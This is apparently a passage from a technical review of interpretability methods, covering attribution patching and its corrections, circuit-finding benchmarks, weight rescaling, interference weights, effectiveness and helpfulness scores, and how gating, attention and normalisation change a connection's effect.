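Attribution patching can greatly underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the query or key barely affects that attention, but a large change can still move it elsewhere. When only one key varies, the head's attention to that position is a logistic function of the key's score. Suppose the score is 8 above the log-sum-exp of the other scores, which gives an attention of 0.9997, and the patch lowers the score by 10. The attention falls to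 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is 0.00034, so the linear estimate is −0.003, about 260 times too small.

Their correction, the QK fix, recomputes this step exactly. It computes the attention pattern that the patched query or key would produce, subtracts the clean pattern, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention pattern. Everything after the softmax is still a linear estimate. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

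The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later layer, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total falls to +0.01, which makes the neuron look ten times less important than it is. The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average.

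As evidence that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues report the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit this explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect effects.

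AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues measured the true effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the largest ones. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* usually improved on it. GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs, because an effect that cancels on one pair often doesn't cancel on another. For many prompt pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

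The test evaluated rankings, so it doesn't show how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones. It also covered only small components. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for whole residual streams, where a patch makes a much larger change. AtP\* can still miss effects, so Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of low-ranked components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest one missed.

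### Newer estimates

Several later methods replace the single slope with an average. Integrated gradients, originally a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs, takes the gradient at several points between the clean and the patched value. In the example of saturated attention, averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −0.89, close to the true value of −0.88. One version moves the activation along this path. Another, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and scores edges. More steps require more compute. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that many steps on a straight path can still fall in flat regions, and constructs a path for each model to avoid them.

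Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error in attribution patching from the terms it drops. The largest is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. They compute this term with one more backward pass, then divide its size by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score. The estimate is probably sound if the score is well below 1, but the error may be as large as the estimate if the score is near 1. They also found that a neuron's own activation function could not predict this term. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's function, with a correlation of only 0.04 between them, so most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded.

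The second-order term helps little if the curve starts out flat. In the attention example, it changes the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.02. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into steps and apply the correction at each one. Five steps bring the estimate in the example to −0.95. On Llama-3.1-8B, their five-step version cut the error by up to 82%.

Attribution patching's errors also follow patterns that a few exact patches can reveal. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that the same components had similar errors on other prompts of the same task. They patched some components exactly and used the errors they measured to correct the other estimates. On single prompts, this lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the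 same compute to verify the largest estimates. For average effects on a factual-recall task, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error.

Relevance patching replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients that distribute the final score from layer to layer while keeping the total constant (*RelP*, 2025). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for Llama in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by holding the attention patterns, the scaling factor in each normalisation, and the sigmoid factor inside each neuron's gate fixed at their values on the current text. They also halve the gradient where two signals multiply, because a gated MLP would otherwise double the score. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their integrated gradients.

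These rules avoid misleading slopes by leaving out some effects. If a component matters only because it changes where a head attends, its estimated influence is zero, and a gate that is almost closed on the current text is treated as staying almost closed. Relevance patching is therefore no better than ordinary gradients at finding a component that would switch something on.

### How well the estimates match real interventions

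The broadest comparison comes from a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It tests methods for finding circuits, meaning small sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Each method scores every edge, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. At each size, it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a matched prompt and computes

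faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. The scores below give the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. The "names" task is the John and Mary task.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
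|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (over inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Gradient estimates did well on most tasks and used a tiny fraction of the compute that exact patching needs. They even did better than exact patching on Qwen, but this doesn't mean they are more accurate than the effects they approximate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and individual effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

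Information flow routes are the most relevant test of whether size indicates influence. The method runs the model without intervening on it and keeps an edge if the vector that one component writes closely resembles the vector that the next one reads, so it measures how much each component contributes. It beat random scores in most cases, but it was nearly always well behind attribution patching and did slightly worse than random on two of the eleven combinations of model and task. A likely reason is that many large contributions are the same whether the answer is John or Mary. The gap almost disappeared on a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, where the probability of ranking a true edge above a false one was 0.71 for information flow routes and 0.73 for attribution patching.

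The replacement value also mattered. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from matched prompts but 0.28 with averages. Some of that gap arises because the test also used matched prompts.

Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching on the same benchmark with Llama-3.1 8B. Its average score was 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching, so it brought little overall improvement for whole heads and MLPs. It made more difference for single neurons. They had the model choose between singular and plural verbs after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and scored every MLP neuron on 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 new pairs, they set all neurons outside the top group to their averages. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit behaved almost exactly like the full model, and removing those 200 destroyed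 nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result. Because this test altered the original model, it is good evidence that the estimates picked out neurons that matter.

They also asked Llama's chat version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 high-scoring ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, despite the group's high scores.

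Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) checked single edges more directly in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, including some whose features describe a whole turn of a conversation rather than one token, and used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects features in later layers. For each of 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, they tested the 40 edges with the highest estimates, for 36,000 interventions in total. In each intervention, they added a vector of length 1 along the earlier feature's direction throughout a turn and measured the change in the later feature's input. The sign of the change matched the estimate almost 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every conversation. The sizes agreed less well, and the agreement weakened as conversations grew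 from two turns to six.

This is an easy test for a linear estimate. A push of length 1 is probably small compared with the residual stream, and the researchers measured the second feature before the step that determines whether it fires. They also tested only the 40 edges with the highest estimates, so they could catch false positives but would have missed any edge whose gradient estimate was wrongly near zero because the feature at its far end was switched off.

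## Why large weights can have little effect

A weight determines how much its target changes per unit of activation in its source. The effect on the output also depends on how active the source is, what else reaches the target, and how probable the affected tokens already are. A large weight can therefore have little effect for several unrelated reasons. An analyst can correct for the arbitrary scale of stored weights from the parameters alone, but the other reasons depend on the text.

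### Rescaling

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's read vector by any positive number c and dividing its write vector by c doesn't change the function it computes, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), as Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) explain in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. A neuron with an input weight of 4 and an output weight of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to one with weights of 1 and 2, although a ranking by input weight would put the first far ahead.

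Some of a gated neuron's weights can be rescaled in the same way. Its activation is Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), so multiplying w_in by a factor multiplies the activation by that factor, and dividing w_out by the same factor cancels the change exactly (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the derivation). The gate vector can't be rescaled this way, because scaling Swish's input does not scale its output by the same factor: Swish(1) is 0.73, but Swish(2) is 1.76 rather than 1.46. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) therefore excludes the gate weights from the rescalable parameters. For a given scale of input, the norm of w_gate does measure how sharply the gate responds.

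Attention heads allow two such trades, one between the query and key matrices and one between the value and output matrices.

Rescaling changes some of the quantities usually read from weights but not others. The table shows the effect of multiplying a neuron's read vector w_in by c and dividing its write vector by c.

| Score | After rescaling |
|---|---|
| Norm of the read vector | Multiplied by c |
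| Norm of the write vector | Divided by c |
| Product of the two norms | Unchanged |
| Cosine between any two weight vectors | Unchanged |
| Vocabulary projection of the write vector | Every score divided by c, same ranking of tokens |
| Virtual weight from the neuron to a later component | Divided by c, while the neuron's activation grows by c |
| Product of the weights along a path through the neuron | Unchanged |
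| Effect of ablating the neuron | Unchanged |

A virtual weight between a token and a logit doesn't change when the matrices in between are rescaled, because the factors cancel in the product. But a virtual weight that starts at a neuron or a transcoder feature is expressed per unit of that component's activation, and the unit is arbitrary. This doesn't affect comparisons between one neuron's weights to different targets, but comparing weights from different neurons also requires knowing how large their activations get.

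Gonon and colleagues tested the consequences for pruning, which removes the weights with the lowest importance scores. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and pruned it by the size of each weight and, separately, by the total size of all path products that include the weight. After retraining, the two methods gave the same accuracy when they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights. The researchers then randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning. Pruning by path products still removed the same weights, but pruning by weight size removed different ones, which sharply reduced accuracy.

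Gradients with respect to the weights have the same flaw. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled attention heads without changing the model's predictions, then ranked the heads by the size of their gradients. Across 66 tests on language classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. Kim also pruned the 22 lowest-ranked heads from one sentiment classifier, once using the ranking from before rescaling and once using the ranking from after. The two sets of pruned heads differed by only four, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 94.8% and the other 50.9%, which is close to guessing. Ranking by ablation gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Attribution patching also avoids this problem, because it multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, and the effects of rescaling on the two cancel.

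Rescaling seems to have much less effect in models as they come out of training than it did in these experiments. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired attention matrices. That fits Gonon and colleagues' finding that weight size worked as well as the path score until they rescaled the network. However, some compression methods rescale weights on purpose, so an analyst can't assume that a released model still has its original scales. Using cosines or complete products avoids the problem whether or not the weights have been rescaled.

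### Sources that are never active

A weight has no effect on a text if its source stays at zero throughout. If the target is a learned feature, a positive weight also has no effect when the target stays inactive whenever the source is active. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall an earlier observation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Many of the model's virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each weight connects were never active together.

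This observation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weights do nothing. A sample of text can miss the contexts in which a feature fires, as happened with many of the supposedly dead features in Gemma-2. A strong negative weight may also keep two features from ever being active together. If the source always switches the target off, the connection looks unused even though it has a large effect.

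Researchers can take activity into account with two measures that require little computation. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only the tokens on which the target is active. A target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to the tokens on which the target is strongly active. Both lower the rank of connections between features that rarely fire together, so they can also miss a weight that keeps its target off.

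Testing every virtual weight in a model like Haiku would take far too much compute, so Turner and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to analyse almost completely. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. They left out normalisation, so each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices, apart from the attention patterns and the MLP. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's error on each token, so the expanded model's outputs exactly match the original's.

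They then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. Some connections run straight through the residual stream, some pass through a head's output-value matrices, and some determine how strongly one token or position attends to another. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for every parameter in the original model.

### Contributions that cancel

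Two large weights can affect the same target in opposite directions. One transcoder feature in this model, which fires on newlines in code, receives its largest positive weights from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and Turner and colleagues found that the two inputs almost cancel. Across 271 texts, each extra unit of input along the direct path came with 0.993 units less through attention. The correlation was not perfect (r² = 0.912), but the sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. An analyst who read only the direct weights would therefore wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

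Cancellation can also make the results of an intervention misleading. Removing only one of two opposing weights would leave the other uncompensated, so each might appear important on its own even though the pair has very little effect. The analyst has to remove both weights, or add up their contributions, to see their joint effect.

The final softmax causes another kind of cancellation. Its probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a component that adds 5 to every token's logit doesn't change them, however large its weights are.

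### Tokens that other paths outweigh

A large weight can also have little effect because its target is very improbable, even if its source is active and nothing opposes it exactly. The tiny model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting the token "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a logit goes to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. The source is always fully active when the token "IN" appears, and both ends have fixed units, so neither inactivity nor rescaling can explain this weight's lack of influence.

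Each logit is a sum over paths, and the other paths lower the logit for "utions" so much that the large weight hardly matters. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The correct answer, "E", wins because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

Turner and colleagues measure this with a score they call effectiveness. It estimates how much the output distribution changes if one removes the weight, measured as KL divergence in nats and averaged over text. Suppose that removing the weight changes the logits by a list of amounts, a. The estimate is half the variance of these amounts, with each token counted according to its probability, so a shift that is equal for all tokens gives zero. A weight w that feeds a single logit changes only that logit, by s × w, where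 s is the activation of the source. The variance then simplifies, and the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the target token and E is the average over text.

Two invented weights show how much p matters. Take s = 1 in both cases, as for a token that is present.

- A weight of 4 into a token with probability 0.000001 has an effectiveness of ½ × 16 × 0.000001 = 0.000008.
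- A weight of 1 into a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105.

The smaller weight is about 13,000 times as effective. The larger one does multiply the odds of its token by about 55, but this only takes the token from one chance in 55 million to one in a million. (The formula is an approximation. The exact divergences are about 0.000003 and 0.09 nats, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

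The formula also corrects for the arbitrary units of a neuron or feature, because when a change of units shrinks w, s grows by the same factor. It gives zero to a weight whose source never fires. In the tiny model, only about 5% of virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero over 537 million tokens, so complete inactivity explains only a small part of why so many of the model's weights have little effect.

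For "IN", the weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings that plausibly continue a word.

### Features that share dimensions

It is unclear why a model would have a large weight toward a continuation it has never seen, but the likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 256-dimensional space can hold at most 256 directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

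The simplest case is storing two features in a single dimension. Let feature A add its value to a number h and feature B subtract its value from h. The network reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). The virtual weights from each feature to itself are 1, and the unwanted weights between A and B are −1, so they are equally large in magnitude. If A alone has a value of 1, then h = 1, and the network correctly reads A as 1 and B as 0, since ReLU discards the negative value. An error occurs only if both features are active. If both are 1, then h = 0 and the network reads both as 0. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.04% of inputs.

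So the network gains a second feature but, in rare cases, makes a mistake. The weight of −1 is a by-product of this tradeoff, and an analyst who looked only at the weight would wrongly conclude that the network uses A to suppress B. Weights like this are called interference weights.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference weights in networks where the ideal circuit is known. The first network has to reproduce 100 input features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. Its ideal circuit connects each feature only to itself, which takes 100 weights. The network stores 2,000 numbers, which determine all 10,000 virtual weights between features. It can't keep those 100 weights and set the other 9,900 to zero, because a matrix product that passes through 20 dimensions can't represent 100 independent connections.

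The real weights were clearly positive in both this network and a second copy trained from a different random start, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

In real language models, real and interference weights overlap in size, so a second network was designed to reflect this. It had to imitate a circuit between 128 input features and 128 output features through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The circuit consisted of eight separate blocks with sparse random connections, about 205 of the 16,384 possible by the stated density. Some interference weights were larger than some of the weights that implemented the circuit, so no cut-off by size could separate the two kinds.

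Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference, which can classify the same weight differently. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the corresponding weight in the ideal circuit, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. Turner and colleagues later adopted this second definition. In principle, researchers could apply either definition to any model, but both take too much compute to cover every weight in a large one.

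The researchers also tested whether scores that take little compute, including the size of the weight, ERA, TWERA and how often both features are active, could identify the weights whose removal raises the loss. The results looked more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit to the loss a score captured than when they counted how many of those weights it found. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

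Arora, Acharya and colleagues at Stanford (2026) have since rebuilt the second network in *Matryoshka attribution*. They reproduced the main pattern, but only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features instead of training it. Weight size, ERA and TWERA all did far worse than scores based on gradients or learned by training. Removing one weight at a time misses interactions, so they tested whole sets, keeping the top-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero. When they ranked the weights with their best learned method, a subset gave a lower loss than the full network, which is direct evidence that some of the removed weights were harmful.

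When two features often occur together, some overlap between their directions can help the network, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and contrasts it with the usual view of interference as noise that the network must filter out. A weight that helps in this way isn't an interference weight under the definition based on loss, so overlap alone is not enough to dismiss a connection.

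An interference weight may also cause errors on unusual inputs. In the example with two features, the weight of −1 rarely matters only because A and B are rarely active together, and a text that activated both would trigger the error. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced.

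### Helpful and harmful weights in a trained model

Effectiveness doesn't distinguish a weight that improves predictions from one that makes them worse. Turner and colleagues therefore also measure helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove a weight. It is negative if the loss falls. For a weight into a single logit, removal changes the loss on one token by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the target token is correct, otherwise 0).

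The second invented weight has w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.3. Removing it raises the loss by 0.79 nats when its target is the correct token and lowers the loss by 0.21 nats when it isn't. The weight's helpfulness is 0.3 × 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.21 = +0.09 if the target is correct 30% of the time, but −0.11 if it is correct only 10% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105 in both cases.

"Utions" is never correct after "IN", so that weight can only do harm, but the harm is tiny each time because the token's probability is so low. This probably also explains why training left the weight in place. Removing it would barely lower the loss, and any change to the stored numbers that removed it would also alter many other virtual weights.

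Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens per weight to determine the sign of its average effect.

Unlike the noisy large weights in the case of "IN", the large weights of a feature that fires on Chinese text are helpful. The most positive ones connect it to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. The most negative ones suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

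A feature for word endings in French and other European languages is an intermediate case. Its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

Helpful and harmful weights occur across the whole range of sizes. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, size is only weakly related to helpfulness. Part of the reason is that sizes vary much less than effectiveness does. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest one, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum.

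To see whether effectiveness does better across the model, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all parts of it. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. For each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. There was a similar gap in weight size for some types of connection but not others.

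They also pruned the expanded model, starting with the weights that had the least effect. On held-out text, the unpruned model had a loss of 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss by less than 0.001 nats, removing 70% by about 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. Pruning by weight size did far worse at every level. It was also worse for each type of connection separately, except for the negative weights from features to logits. This is the study's strongest evidence against judging connections by size, because it covers the whole model and measures the combined effect of removing many weights.

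The comparison somewhat favours effectiveness, which uses the model's output probabilities on hundreds of millions of tokens, while weight size uses no text. It therefore shows how much information about the text adds, not that weight size is worthless. ERA and TWERA also use text, and Turner and colleagues found them quite similar to effectiveness.

Even after accounting for effectiveness, the model was too complex to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The share was still in the tens of percent when the researchers counted only weights whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, though with a billion tokens even a negligible effect can pass that test. They estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the original model's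 parameter count. Preserving 99% of the helpfulness would take 13.6% of the weights.

In the sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. Interference from the harmful weights makes the model harder to interpret, but it only slightly worsens the model's performance on ordinary text.

Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the basis, the set of tokens, features and logits in which they expressed the model. The same computation could require many weights in one basis and few in another, such as one where a single unit stands for all tokens that end a word. Their transcoder also contains features that respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably have the same problem. But an imperfect transcoder can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because that path runs from a token to a logit without passing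 through any learned feature.

The size of the model is a more serious limit. It has one layer, so the results don't cover connections that act through many later layers. It was also trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have removed some of the harmful weights. The researchers say that neither effectiveness nor helpfulness is practical to compute for all connections in the largest models, where analysts will still need substitutes that take less computation, such as ERA and TWERA.

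The 331 million virtual weights are computed from only 2.9 million stored numbers, so no edit to the original model could remove one virtual weight and leave the rest unchanged. The experiments measure what each connection contributes to the expanded model's predictions, but they don't provide a way to delete interference from the transformer itself.

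## How gating gives weak connections large effects

The mechanisms that suppress a large weight can also amplify a small one. The clearest example in most recent language models is the gated neuron, whose sensitivity to each incoming connection depends on numbers that the rest of the network computes from the text. A connection with a tiny stored weight can therefore still change the output a lot.

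The usual kind of gated neuron is SwiGLU. Noam Shazeer proposed it in 2020 along with several variants, and found that transformers performed better with gated neurons than with ordinary ones. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it.

### How a gated neuron responds to a small change

Let x be the normalised residual stream at the neuron's input, and write

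g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x.

The neuron adds Swish(g) × u × w_out to the stream. Swish(g) equals g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) rises from 0 to 1 as g increases. The gate is open when g is large and positive, so the activation is about g × u, and nearly closed when g is large and negative, so the activation is close to 0.

Now suppose an earlier component adds an extra amount δ of some direction d to x. This raises g by δ × (w_gate · d) and u by δ × (w_in · d). Both dot products are virtual weights, and we can call them the gate link and the input link. By the product rule, the neuron's output changes by roughly

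δ × [Swish′(g) × u × (w_gate · d) + Swish(g) × (w_in · d)] × w_out,

where Swish′(g) is the slope of Swish at g.

The stored weights determine the two links and w_out, but not the factors that multiply the links. The gate link's multiplier is Swish′(g) × u, and the input link's is Swish(g). Since g and u add up what all earlier components have written, those components set both multipliers. Two invented cases with δ = 1 show how much this can matter:

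- **A gate link of 0.1, with g = 0 and u = 20.** The write raises g to 0.1 and Swish(g) from 0 to 0.0525, so the activation rises by 20 × 0.0525 = 1.05. (The formula gives 1.00, because it ignores the curvature of Swish.)
- **An input link of 1, with g = −4.** Swish(−4) is −0.07, so the activation changes by −0.07, whatever the value of u.

The gate link is a tenth as large as the input link but has about 15 times the effect. The input link and its effect also have opposite signs, because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs.

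This comparison depends on a large u. With u = 1, the gate link would change the activation by only 0.05. It also mixes units, because one can rescale w_in and compensate in w_out, but not w_gate. It is fairer to compare the same link in different contexts:

| g | u | Gate link's multiplier | Input link's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 3.93 |
| 4 | −20 | −21.1 | 3.93 |
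| −4 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| −4 | 20 | −1.05 | −0.07 |

The input link has 55 times as much effect when g is 4 as when g is −4, and in the opposite direction. The gate link's multiplier varies even more because it also depends on u. It changes sign when u does, and also changes sign when g falls below about −1.28, where Swish slopes downwards. So both the size and the sign of a connection's effect can vary from text to text. This is still true in bilinear layers, which drop the Swish function, because g and u still multiply each other.

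### Thresholds and inhibition

A feature with a threshold has a simpler gate, which opens or closes depending on the feature's own total input. Many transcoder features use JumpReLU, a function that passes an input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives +1.2 from one component and −0.3 from another. The total is 0.9, so the feature is off. If we remove the weak inhibitor, the total rises to 1.2 and the feature switches on with an activation of 1.2, four times the size of the inhibitor's contribution. (With plain ReLU, removing a contribution can also switch a feature on, but it can't change the activation by more than the contribution's own size.)

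The simplest estimate of a weight w's effect on a feature treats the gate as frozen. It multiplies w by the source's activation s when the feature is active, and counts zero when the feature is off. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that this assigns zero to a weight that keeps a feature off, because the weight acts on exactly the tokens that the estimate ignores. The estimate can also be too high for a weight that helps turn a feature on. If the weight contributes 3 to a total input of 1.1, the estimate is 3, but removing the weight can lower the activation by only 1.1.

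For weights that feed features, Turner and colleagues therefore recompute the activation without the weight:

change = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s × w),

where f_pre is the feature's total input and f is its activation. For the inhibitor above, this gives 0 − JumpReLU(0.9 + 0.3) = −1.2. The calculation includes gate flips, in which removing a weight turns a feature on or off. It takes more computation than the frozen estimate because the result is no longer the weight times an average over the text. Instead, one has to recompute it for each weight on every token where the source is active.

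The newline feature from the previous section shows why inhibition matters. It fires strongly on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace. Its 50 highest activations all occur inside repeated declaration blocks, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. But the newline token has only a small positive weight to the feature, and the strongest negative weights come from the whitespace tokens.

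Since the inputs from position almost cancel, the input that makes the feature fire has to come from earlier tokens through attention. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so they need much more of this input before the feature fires. The attention input indicates the right kind of code, and the direct weights block that signal on tokens other than newlines.

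When Turner and colleagues sorted the feature's weights by effectiveness or helpfulness, the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight ranked highest. Sorting by absolute size would have found the whitespace weights but not the newline weight. Looking only for the largest positive weights would have missed both.

Mixture-of-experts models have another gate of this kind. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) explains that an MLP layer in these models consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Weights in the other experts have no effect on that token, however large they are. A weak connection to the router can have a large effect when two experts have similar scores. If the last selected expert scores 2.00 and the next one 1.98, raising the lower score by 0.03 replaces one expert's entire set of weights with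 the other's.

### Attention

Attention also multiplies signals. A head's score for two positions is the product of the vector at the later position, the QK matrix W_QK and the vector x at the earlier position. If a component adds δ in direction d at the later position, the score changes by δ × (d · W_QK x). A connection that barely affects one score can therefore have a large effect on another, depending on what the earlier position contains.

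The softmax then makes every position's attention depend on every score. Turner and colleagues derive this effect exactly. Suppose removing a QK weight lowers one position's score by c, and the head originally gave that position attention A. Let

r = 1 − A × (1 − e^(−c)).

The attention to that position falls to A × e^(−c) / r, and the attention to every other position grows by a factor of 1/r. Suppose three positions receive attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we lower the first position's score by 1. Then r is 0.68, and the attention becomes 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The removed weight had no direct connection to the other two positions, but removing it changed how much the head reads from both. If the first position's attention had been only 0.001, the same change in its score would have shifted just 0.0006 of the attention.

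The head's output changes by

−((1 − r) / r) × (v − v̄),

where v is what the head would write if it attended only to the affected position, and v̄ is what it wrote before the change. If every position would lead the head to write the same thing, then v equals v̄ and even a large QK weight has no effect. But if the affected position contains the one name that the head has to copy, a modest weight can determine the answer.

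When Turner and colleagues calculate the effectiveness of QK weights, they assume that a change in attention doesn't turn any features on or off. Their scores therefore include the effects of turning features on or off for weights that feed into features, but not for weights that change where a head attends.

### Normalisation and entropy neurons

Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before each attention layer and MLP, and again before the unembedding. Everything earlier components wrote to the stream contributes to that size. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), each component can therefore affect almost every later one, even if their weights don't line up.

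A component's effect on the rest of the stream through normalisation is usually tiny. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and a component adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream's length grows by only 0.005%. If the added vector had a length of 75 instead, the stream's length would grow to 125, and normalisation would scale everything already in the stream to 0.8 times its previous size. If the new vector had no direct effect on the logits, they would all shrink by a fifth.

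Shrinking the logits makes a prediction less confident without changing which token ranks first. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 5. Multiplying both logits by 0.8 reduces the difference to 4. The loss then rises from 0.007 to 0.018 nats if the favoured token is correct, and falls from 5.01 to 4.02 nats if the other token is correct.

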